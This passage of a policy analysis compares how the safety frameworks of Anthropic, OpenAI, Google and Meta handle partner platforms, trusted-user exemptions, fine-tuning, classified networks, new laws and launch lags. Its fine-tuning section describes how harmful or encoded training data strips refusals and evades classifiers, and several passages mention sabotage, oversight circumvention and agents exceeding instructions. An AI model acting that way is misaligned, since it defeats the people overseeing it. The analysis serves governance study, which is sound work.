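Version 3.4 still covers partners in two indirect ways. First, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It designed those protections under a standard that covered partner platforms, so letting them lapse on those platforms would arguably break the promise. Second, Anthropic must describe each model's safeguards in its Risk Reports and discuss how well they work. If many customers reach a model through Amazon or Google, an honest report would have to mention those platforms.

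But Anthropic no longer has to address partners separately, so a Risk Report could describe the safeguards on Anthropic's own API without making clear which of them also apply elsewhere. This omission would have breached version 2.2 of the policy, but would now only be a weakness in the report.

The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts "for consistency with this policy". The scope of that review has widened slightly, because version 2.2 defined major contracts as deployment partnerships, while version 3.4 gives these as one example. The officer could therefore also review a large government contract that isn't a deployment partnership. However, the officer has less to check a contract against. In 2025 the officer could check whether a partner's filters met the ASL-3 criteria, whereas the 2026 check is whether the contract fits Anthropic's general plans.

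OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no rule about models that other companies host, although Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud. The Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether a new host counts as a significant change in deployment conditions. OpenAI also expects to reuse safeguards, writing that most deployments may need "few new safeguards and associated stress-testing". Reuse is efficient when the new deployment resembles the old one, but risky when different companies operate safeguards of the same name on different platforms.

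OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that OpenAI chooses safety measures "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A change of host would be a natural condition to list. The document's examples of events that could require an updated report include changes in how OpenAI integrates a model into its own systems, but they don't mention a partner's systems.

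### Exemptions for trusted users

Some customers need a model with weaker safeguards. A vaccine laboratory may ask about the same viruses as someone planning an attack, and a filter that checks only the text can't always tell them apart. A company that tests banks' computer systems needs the model to find flaws and show how to exploit them. Giving these customers only the public version protects against misuse but also denies defenders useful tools.

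Developers respond by vetting customers instead of checking the text. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a tiered system in which it would assess potential partners' trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use is. It called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning it would make up for the safeguards Anthropic relaxed.

Version 2.2 of the policy explicitly allowed Anthropic to share a model with reduced safeguards if it set criteria for doing so and demonstrated that its other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". Those controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan. Version 3.4 keeps the exemption and lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among the company's protections. It drops the equivalence test, although Anthropic makes a similar promise to keep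 its measures at least as robust overall.

OpenAI treats trust as a safeguard. It can argue that the people with access won't misuse the model, instead of relying on refusals or monitoring, and calls this "trust-based access". Supporting measures include identity checks, established customer relationships, special usage rules and gradual release to wider groups. OpenAI can also vary what each customer may do, for example by limiting their number of requests or their access to fine-tuning.

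The evidence for trust-based access is thinner than the evidence for refusals or monitoring. OpenAI lists several ways to test whether a model resists jailbreaks, including expert attacks and public bounties, and several ways to test monitoring, such as measuring how quickly staff patch a known jailbreak. For trust-based access it lists only one, expanding access gradually while watching for abuse. The case for trusting a customer therefore depends on being able to monitor that customer, but some of the customers who most want an exemption, such as defense contractors, are also likely to want privacy.

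Exemptions can be more dangerous in combination than they look one at a time. Suppose a developer exempts a security company from its cyber filters because it has vetted the company and can monitor its use. Later, the company moves to a cloud marketplace because its other systems are there. The following year, it negotiates a no-retention agreement to protect its clients' secrets. Each decision may seem reasonable to whoever approves it, but an attacker who stole one employee's password would have an unfiltered model and leave no record with the developer. The vetting would still be accurate, since the company has done nothing wrong.

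Anthropic and OpenAI both expected cybersecurity to need selective access. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic said it might use tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, to give verified defenders fuller use of its models. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two months later, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it presented as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents".

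Vetting a customer can't establish that an agent is aligned. A background check on a security company provides evidence about the company's intentions, but an agent probing a client's network could exceed its instructions no matter who gave them. OpenAI rightly lists trust-based access only among its safeguards against malicious users. A cyber access program for agents therefore also needs containment and monitoring that work on the customer's systems.

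### Hosted fine-tuning

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples of the behavior it wants, and the developer uses them to train a private copy of the model. An insurance company might upload 5,000 past claims with the correct classification for each. The developer runs the copy on its own computers, and the insurer sends it requests.

The same training process can teach a model to sort claims or to answer dangerous questions. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that a small number of harmful examples, sent through a commercial fine-tuning service, can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse. Customers can also weaken refusals unintentionally with ordinary data, perhaps because a model trained to always give a direct answer becomes less likely to decline.

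Filtering the uploaded data stops careless attempts but is less effective against someone who disguises harmful training data. Researchers have trained models on encoded text, in which no single example looks harmful, and then sent harmful requests in the same encoding. They have also found that narrow training can have wide effects. For instance, some models trained to write insecure code without warning the user gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A filter that looks for dangerous topics would be unlikely to reject such data.

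Even so, a hosted service is much safer than a download, because the developer keeps controls that it loses once someone has the weights. Fine-tuning doesn't affect a separate classifier that reads the model's answers, so the developer can still block a dangerous reply from a model that no longer refuses. The developer can also read the training data, see the traffic, ban the customer and delete the adapted copy.

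That advantage depends on the developer keeping its filters on. An encoded conversation may get past a classifier that can't decode it, and a trusted customer with an exemption may not be subject to a classifier. A developer that offers both fine-tuning and exemptions should probably treat the combination almost like an open-weight release for that customer, although the developer can still end the customer's access.

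Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to filter customers' training data and run automated tests on the fine-tuned models. It negotiated a very limited number of exceptions individually, and considered them only for extremely low-risk uses that involved its own staff. When testing whether a model was close to a dangerous threshold, Anthropic also allowed for the possibility that someone would use its fine-tuning products to make the model more capable. It said this effect was very difficult to estimate.

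For ASL-3 models, version 2.2 kept the 2023 warning that "unmoderated fine-tuning access" for "untrusted users" could make the attack tests impossible to pass. A service that screens data, or that only vetted customers can use, might therefore pass. Version 3.4 has no equivalent text, so Anthropic could now offer fine-tuning of its most capable models without breaking a specific rule, as long as it kept its general protections in place.

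OpenAI says fine-tuning can bring a model back under its framework. But according to a footnote, models that "we distill, fine-tune, or quantize" from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. (Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.) It isn't clear whether "we" covers changes that OpenAI's computers make on a customer's instructions.

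The most sensible reading is that OpenAI should assess the fine-tuning service once, before launch, and assume that some customers will try to misuse it. Fully testing every customer's copy would be impractical, since a popular service could produce thousands. Meta comes closer to stating this directly, since its 2026 framework calls for the same tests on models with a fine-tuning service as on open releases.

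Such tests measure capability and would not necessarily reveal that harmless training had made a copy deceptive or careless. To detect that, a developer would need to run alignment tests on the adapted copies themselves. Anthropic's old requirement for automated checks partly met this need, but it covered only harmlessness, not whether an agent might sabotage its user's work.

### Models on classified networks

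Deploying a model on a classified network limits the developer's oversight more than any other channel does. The government controls the computers, the people who use them and the usage records. The developer may not be allowed to know what the model is doing, in which case it can't monitor the use or report on it publicly.

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, in June 2025. It said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others but refused less often when working with classified information. This exemption for trusted users is built into the model, so developers can relax safeguards other than filters. It makes sense for intelligence analysts, who would get little from a model that declined to discuss secret documents.

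Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is poorly suited to models that only government agencies can use. Like previews for trusted partners, these models are neither publicly nor internally deployed, so Risk Reports need not cover them. If such a model were closely related to a public one, the analysis of the public model might cover most of its risks, but it would not account for differences in what the model refuses or for what it could access on a government network.

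Anthropic expects high-stakes misalignment to appear first inside AI companies, but says the danger may later apply to systems "deployed within government". It plans to respond by describing its models' tendencies and its monitoring practices in Risk Reports. On a classified network, however, Anthropic may have no monitoring to describe. It may also withhold information from the public reports because of national security restrictions or contracts with third parties, though it promises to disclose that it has done so.

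Outside reviewers could see more than the public, because Anthropic would remove only what the law requires or what it must to protect its legal rights. The law would presumably require it to remove classified facts. Under the older policy, when Anthropic deployed a model only to a limited group, it expected to share the details of its tests with a relevant US government body instead of publishing them. That works for a private preview, but it would be an odd form of oversight for a model whose only customer was the US government.

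Because monitoring and outside scrutiny are so limited, the developer has to rely on the model's training and the contract's restrictions. In 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, challenged Anthropic over both.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public account of the dispute is the opinion of a federal appeals court, which the news site Bot Mutiny summarized in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and it refused.

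On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The two prohibitions did not come from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. The company uses separate usage rules for most other harms. No capability threshold was at issue, so a court could have decided the whole case without mentioning the policy. The dispute matters here because it was about the same four kinds of control.

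The Department's complaint was that Anthropic had too much control. According to the opinion, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode resulted from a misunderstanding. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

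If those reports are right, a developer may see little of what happens in such a channel. Anthropic had to ask the contractor, whereas on its own API it could have checked the logs. The Department also treated the inquiry as evidence of risk, which gives other developers a reason not to ask.

Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". That seems plausible for a model on a closed network, and it would mean the company had already lost one of the main API controls, the ability to withdraw a model at once. The appeals court thought Anthropic's statement did not settle the question. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through the training of each new version, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever. Justice Department lawyers had made a related point when explaining the Department's position in the company's other lawsuit, describing AI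 models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The court was right that a developer that can't reach a model on a classified network still has control, because it decides what the model's successor will refuse to do. The customer can't tell from the weights what the developer decided. This control is useful for a safety framework because it is the only way to correct a flaw in a model the developer can't monitor, but to a military customer it looks like a supplier's hold over its operations.

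Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military needs "full access" to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the Department (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Elected governments answer to voters and courts in a way that a company doesn't, and few people would want a supplier to be able to veto a lawful operation halfway through. But the developer usually knows better than the customer how its model fails. A rule against fully autonomous weapons may reflect a judgment about reliability as well as ethics, and a legal use can still be beyond what the model can do safely.

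The courts disagreed more about the penalty than about the right to set terms. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the two designations. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order leaves the Department free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but doesn't let it use the disagreement to cut the company off from other agencies or from unrelated business with military contractors.

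On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a different law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. The majority read that definition to include the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public support of AI regulation.

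Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her view, the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

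On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use at the end of February, soon after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said it accepted language allowing lawful uses but would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. That would preserve more of the API controls than an ordinary classified deployment, since OpenAI could still update its filters and see something of how people used the model.

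It would also leave OpenAI able to alter the guardrails, one of the powers Michael cited against Anthropic in his memorandum. The Department was apparently willing to accept that power in a supplier that agreed to its wording. But under the majority's reading of the law, good intentions don't protect a supplier, so the Department could in principle raise the same objection if OpenAI later tightened a filter that the military wanted loosened.

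A developer whose policy requires it to patch, restrict or withdraw a dangerous model would have to reserve the right to do so in its government contracts. Since the September ruling, reserving that right has carried a legal risk in the United States. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework specifies what the company will do if a government customer refuses a safeguard that the framework requires.

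## New laws as a rival explanation for the additions

AI companies added rules on internal agents, changed tools and released weights while those uses were spreading. In the same years, California, the European Union and New York were writing rules for frontier developers, some of which cover the same subjects. Either the new uses or the government rules could explain the additions. For example, a company might add a clause on internal use because its staff had begun to rely on agents, or because a law required one.

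### How to tell whether a mode forced an amendment

To say that a mode of use forced an amendment means that the company would not have made the change, or not at that time, if the mode hadn't existed. Nobody can observe this directly, but the claim is reasonable if three things are true:

1. The amendment names the mode. A clause on "agentic systems" does, and a general promise to manage risk doesn't.
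2. The company's stated reasons mention the mode.
3. No other cause explains the amendment as well.

The wording is easy to check but is weak evidence, since a drafter may list a mode for completeness. Stated reasons are reliable only if the company is candid, and it may prefer to credit its own learning rather than pressure from a regulator.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part, because models became useful as agents by becoming more capable. One way to separate the effects of agent use from those of greater capability is to imagine an equally capable model that only answers questions. A threshold for biological knowledge would still make sense for that model, but a rule about agents on the company's network would not.

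If a law prompted an amendment, the amendment would probably appear close to the law's dates and use its terms. The law would explain only the changes it requires, so a company that went much further must have had another reason.

### What the laws require

The EU's rules applied first. According to the European Commission, providers of the most advanced models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In the meantime it held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, so it could influence them before its enforcement powers began. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

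Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The EU published the final version on 10 July 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not.

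California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no company has had to comply with it yet.

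The table draws on three texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law; the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the EU Code; and the RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of deployment | Making a model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | None. The duties cover developing a model, placing it on the market and using it, including the developer's own use | Same as California |
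| Internal use | The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages the risks of internal use. The state gets a confidential summary of any such assessment, normally every three months | The company may use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its report must describe that use, including any role in developing or testing other models | Same duties, on a schedule that the state must approve if it isn't every three months |
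| New tools and integrations | A new public report for a "substantially modified" model. The company explains how it decides what counts | An updated risk report if new tools or integrations materially change the model or its use | Same as California |
| Released weights | No separate rule, but a download counts as deployment | Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company releases the model. Security duties end when it publishes the weights | Same as California |
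| Changes to the framework | The new text and a justification, within 30 days of a material change | A changelog that explains how and why | Same as California |

SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe its approach. The company has to write something about internal use, but it chooses the safeguards, and the law doesn't define what counts as using a model "extensively" inside the company. The company must then follow what it has published. New York can fine a company up to $1 million the first time it breaks its own framework and up to $3 million after that.

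California's SB 53 defines deployment in a way that settles a case Anthropic's policy leaves open. If Anthropic gives a new model to ten partner companies, they are third parties, so it has deployed the model and must publish a report by the time they get it. A preview whose main purpose is to evaluate the model is exempt. The law is less useful for classified networks, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

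The EU Code is stricter about tools. For example, if adding a browser and a command line to a model already on sale would materially change what it can do, the company has to repeat its risk assessment and update its report before customers get the tools. OpenAI's own framework sets no such deadline.

The Code is weaker on models that never reach customers. Signatories have to manage risk throughout a model's life, but the fixed deadlines for a full assessment apply only to models that reach the market. Companies must complete the first assessment before release and normally repeat it at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Google's framework has a similar gap.

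When a law resembles a framework, lawmakers may also have copied the framework. In SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic had set safeguards for internal use in October 2024, and OpenAI had extended its framework to internal agents in April 2025, both before SB 53 became law.

### Separate documents for legal duties

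In several companies' documents, the influence of the laws is visible in the wording.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to address "specific regulatory obligations", and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Some passages in the new document closely follow the laws. It covers some internal models for risks "resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", and the wording in SB 53 is "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI also promises safety measures that take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", a phrase from the Code. The document's figures for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, also match SB 53 and are far below those in the Preparedness Framework.

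Harmful manipulation is the clearest example of a law adding a subject. OpenAI's beta framework rated models for persuasion, but persuasion is not a tracked category in version 2. The EU Code lists manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess, and OpenAI's governance document covers it, though thinly. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability tiers for manipulation, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

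OpenAI's text is also narrower than the Code on tools. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a reason to update a report. OpenAI's examples include further training and riskier integrations into its own systems, but not new tools.

OpenAI now designates the governance document as its official framework under SB 53. This may matter for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, which depended on a table in the Preparedness Framework. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the table is not in the document the law requires it to follow. Ignoring the table would still carry some legal risk, because California also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

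Anthropic similarly separated its legal duties from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it would address legal requirements that go beyond the policy "through separate documents", and it uses a Frontier Compliance Framework for those requirements. It also declined to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk in the policy. The laws are therefore a weaker explanation for the policy's contents, since Anthropic had another place to put what the laws required.

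Meta put more of the legal material in its main framework. The training cutoff in its April 2026 version is essentially SB 53's cutoff for a frontier model. SB 53 is also a good explanation for Meta's move away from the "uniquely enable" test, though Meta could have reached the same view independently. The law excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's model provides the same information.

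### The reasons the companies gave

When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it cited increasingly agentic systems and more frequent releases as reasons. The first supports the new rule covering "any agentic system", and the second would explain why OpenAI wanted a rule to decide which updates need testing. Neither reason concerns staff use or released weights.

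The final Code and SB 53 both came later, so neither could have required the April changes. OpenAI could still have anticipated them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that it had taken nine months and several rounds, with feedback from providers.

Google's version 3.0 has the clearest stated reason for a rule on internal use. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that companies would probably integrate models capable of accelerating AI research into their own development work, where the models might take actions that nobody had directed. Google therefore extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of such models. The announcement mentions no law and came a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

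Version 3.0 of Google's framework shows signs of influence from the EU Code, which Google had signed. Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation about ten weeks after the EU published the final Code. Google also said its risk assessment involves identifying risks, analyzing capabilities and making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The Code requires the same steps in the same order, ending with a "systemic risk acceptance determination". Google credited its own research for the manipulation level, and that research may be part of the explanation. But if the Code influenced these parts of version 3.0, it may also have influenced the rule on internal use.

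Google gave fewer reasons for version 3.1. In a post updated in April 2026, Flynn and colleagues write that the new Tracked Capability Levels should help Google detect "potential less extreme risks sooner". This aim fits the laws, since SB 53 covers incidents much smaller than the disasters the first frameworks were written for. The exemption for small private releases also resembles California's exclusion of access for evaluation.

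The new laws explain Google's revised rule on internal use less well. Google's old term, "large scale", was close to SB 53's "extensively", but Google replaced it with "high-risk" after the law took effect. The post doesn't explain this change or the exemption. California requires a published justification for material modifications, though Google may consider both changes clarifications.

### Anthropic's rewrite and GovAI's analysis

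Anthropic came closest to saying that new modes had made its framework outdated. Its announcement of version 3.0 recalled that language models "were essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the first version in 2023. It said that models could now use computers and take a series of actions on their own, and that new risks had emerged with each ability. But Anthropic offered this as background and gave different reasons for the rewrite.

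One was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

Anthropic also said that the political climate was opposed to regulation and that a single company might be unable to build some safeguards. In the policy itself, it described a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused to add protections while others continued.

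These reasons explain what Anthropic removed, including the fixed safeguards for future models and the implied promise to pause, but not why it added internal models to its new Risk Reports. A better explanation for that addition is Anthropic's concern about sabotage by models, which predates SB 53. In May 2025, its changelog already described "autonomous internal sabotage" as a threat at its research threshold.

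In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also treat the collective action problem as the main justification. Their second justification is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to add costly safeguards or even pause.

This incentive fits the timing. Version 3.0 removed the AI R&D-4 threshold and the duty to produce an affirmative case two weeks after Anthropic admitted that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Rising capability therefore explains much of the rewrite, because the old commitments were about to become difficult to meet.

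Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. However, they note that the pause commitment always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 it also applied if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that admitting the constraints is better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow, and they welcome the coverage of internal models.

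They observe that Risk Reports contain roughly the information that California and the EU expect in their own reports. Anthropic could have designed one process to serve all three. But the summaries of internal use under California's SB 53 are confidential, and the law did not require Anthropic to publish a full risk analysis.

Their account of Anthropic's motives relies largely on the company's statements and on a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, so it doesn't independently confirm those motives. But it does count against the idea that agents or internal use forced the rewrite, because two careful critics explained the change without citing either.

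### Which explanation fits each mode

The table applies the test to the main additions.

| Mode | Amendment | Names the mode | Reasons mention it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | OpenAI's rule on agentic systems, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | The mode and rising capability |
| Internal use | Google's rule on large-scale internal deployments, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | The mode, rising capability and probably the EU Code |
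| Internal use | Anthropic's Risk Reports on internal models, February 2026 | Yes | Not in the main reasons | Concern about sabotage, with some help from the laws |
| Training and testing | OpenAI's planned rewrite, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | The mode, through an incident, and rising capability |
| Open weights | OpenAI's clause on releasing weights, April 2025 | Yes | No | Probably the mode |
| Open weights | Meta's new standard for dangerous models, April 2026 | No | No | Probably SB 53 |
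| Third-party channels | OpenAI's wording on distribution, May 2026 | Indirectly | No | The EU Code |

There is good evidence that agents prompted OpenAI's clause. A model that only answered questions wouldn't need one, and the clause came before the final laws. It is less clear that agents shaped the whole revision, because in the same version OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and replication out of its tracked categories, which would be odd if agents were the main concern.

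The causes are hardest to separate for internal use. A model that can do AI research becomes dangerous inside a company largely because staff use it for that research, so the danger comes from both the capability and the internal use. The laws probably explain why large developers now have to write about internal use at all, but they leave most of the details to the companies. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its specific requirements for internal safeguards with reports, which the law apparently allowed.

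The case that the additions were forced is strongest for training and testing. The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and OpenAI announced its rewrite 16 days later, so the timing makes the law a serious rival explanation. But OpenAI had signed a Code that already required signatories to run models in sandboxes and manage risk during development, and it had left its framework unchanged for a year under those duties. It announced the rewrite within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face incident, and said the new framework should better reflect the environments its models operate in. The prospect of fines may have added urgency. Astra's hacking ability was a separate cause, because it brought OpenAI to a Critical level for which it had no written standard.

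Anthropic had similar incidents and paused some of its training, but it doesn't appear to have amended its policy in response. A mode can therefore force a company to change its practice without changing its framework.

OpenAI's clause on released weights does not meet the test's requirement on stated reasons. The evidence that open weights prompted the clause is circumstantial but strong, since the company was already planning an open-weight model. For Meta, the evidence points to a new law instead, because the company had been releasing weights for years before it changed its standard, and the new wording closely follows a law that had just taken effect.

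Third-party channels produced the fewest additions. OpenAI's version 2 lists fine-tuning as a change that can require new tests, but the reasons it gives don't explain why. Anthropic had detailed rules on partners before any of these laws and removed them afterwards. SB 53 gives companies little reason to write new rules on government use.

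## How long the frameworks took to catch up with the products

Many of the new provisions came after the products they cover. For each developer and mode of use, the lag is the number of days from the developer's first product in that mode to the first provision in its framework that names the mode. If a company starts selling an agent on 1 March and adds a rule about agents on 1 June, its lag is 92 days. If the rule comes first, the lag is negative.

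A passage counts as a provision if it obliges the company to test, protect or decide something because people use a model in a particular way. A passing mention doesn't count. A product counts from the day people outside the company could first use it, even as a preview, because a model can do harm in a preview.

Whether a framework came before or after a product can depend on which launch date is used. Amazon announced a preview of Claude on Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, on 13 April 2023, and opened the service to all customers on 28 September. Anthropic's first policy, which promised to hold distribution partners to similar safety measures, took effect on 19 September, 159 days after the preview was announced and nine days before the full launch.

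### Text, practice and decisions

A company can change the wording of its framework, change what its staff do, or make a different decision because of a rule. These seldom happen on the same day. Three dates for OpenAI's agents show how far apart they can be, starting from Operator's launch on 23 January 2025:

- **Practice, 0 days.** OpenAI had already run its autonomy tests on Operator and published the ratings with the product.
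- **Text, 82 days.** Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the first to name agentic systems, came out on 15 April 2025.
- **Decision, 175 days.** On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, because it had rated the agent High in biology and chemistry.

The last date makes the framework look quicker to catch up than it was, because the biology rule made the difference. The rule on agentic systems only determines whether OpenAI has to test a system, and OpenAI would have tested ChatGPT agent anyway as a frontier product for outside customers. No public record shows that the agent rule changed a decision.

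Practice usually changes before the policy does, because staff have to deal with a new product long before anyone redrafts the text. When OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework, it listed Operator and its research agent, deep research, among the releases for which it had already published test results. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found that it had replaced the sample autonomy tasks in its first policy with tests it considered better, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, and responded by loosening the requirement, lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

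Decisions about applying a framework tend to come last, because an if-then rule has no effect until a model meets its condition. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment when the company used a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity 296 days after publishing Version 2, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and then decided that the clause didn't apply.

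OpenAI had already written in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported this on 10 December, 57 days before GPT-5.3-Codex's system card came out. The ambiguity was in one row of a table, and OpenAI had eight weeks to reread it, which makes finding it so late harder to excuse.

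On 7 August 2026, 479 days after version 2, OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new security requirements because it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. This was the first clear case of a rule about a model's own capabilities delaying work inside OpenAI.

Companies also make such decisions when no rule requires them. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026 that it had suspended internal access to its long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure, although version 2 did not require this. A count based only on the frameworks' text would miss such decisions.

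### The agent launches

The table shows the main agent products alongside the framework each company had at the time. The launch dates come from the companies' announcements, and the framework dates from Anthropic, from OpenAI, and from *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's list of versions.

| Launch | Product | First users | Framework in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Claude computer use (Anthropic) | Developers, in a public beta | RSP 2.0, seven days old |
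| 11 December 2024 | Project Mariner, a browser agent (Google) | A small group of testers | FSF 1.0 |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | US subscribers to the most expensive plan | Beta framework |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code, a coding agent (Anthropic) | A limited research preview | RSP 2.0 |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex, a cloud coding agent (OpenAI) | Paying subscribers | Version 2, 31 days old |
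| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Paying subscribers | Version 2 |
| 7 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | Developers, in a public preview | FSF 3.0, 15 days old |

Operator's interval was 82 days, counting the 8 days left in January after the launch, 28 in February, 31 in March and 15 in April.

The 82 days between Operator's launch and version 2 of OpenAI's framework were a short wait for OpenAI, which let 484 days pass between the beta and version 2. If a product launches at a random point in a gap of that length, and the next version covers it, the average wait is 242 days. Operator launched late in the gap, so the short wait was partly luck. Google has updated its framework more regularly, with 263, 230 and 207 days between versions, which would give an average wait of about four months.

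Eighty-two days looks longer when compared with how quickly models improve. OpenAI reported that scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If a company takes three months to write a rule, it may end up with a noticeably stronger model than the one the rule was written for.

The starting date is also debatable. Operator is the better choice because it was the first OpenAI product to take over a whole task in a browser. The lag would be more than two years if counted from March 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT browse the web and run code through plugins, before any framework existed. But a plugin typically fetched something or ran a calculation in the course of one answer, while the user stayed in charge of the task.

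Anthropic and Google have no rule like OpenAI's for agents as a kind of product. Anthropic's concern about sabotage comes nearest, while Google assesses agency and tool use only as abilities, whatever product the model is used in. On a strict count, neither framework had caught up by 5 December 2026, when the lag was 774 days for Anthropic and 724 for Google.

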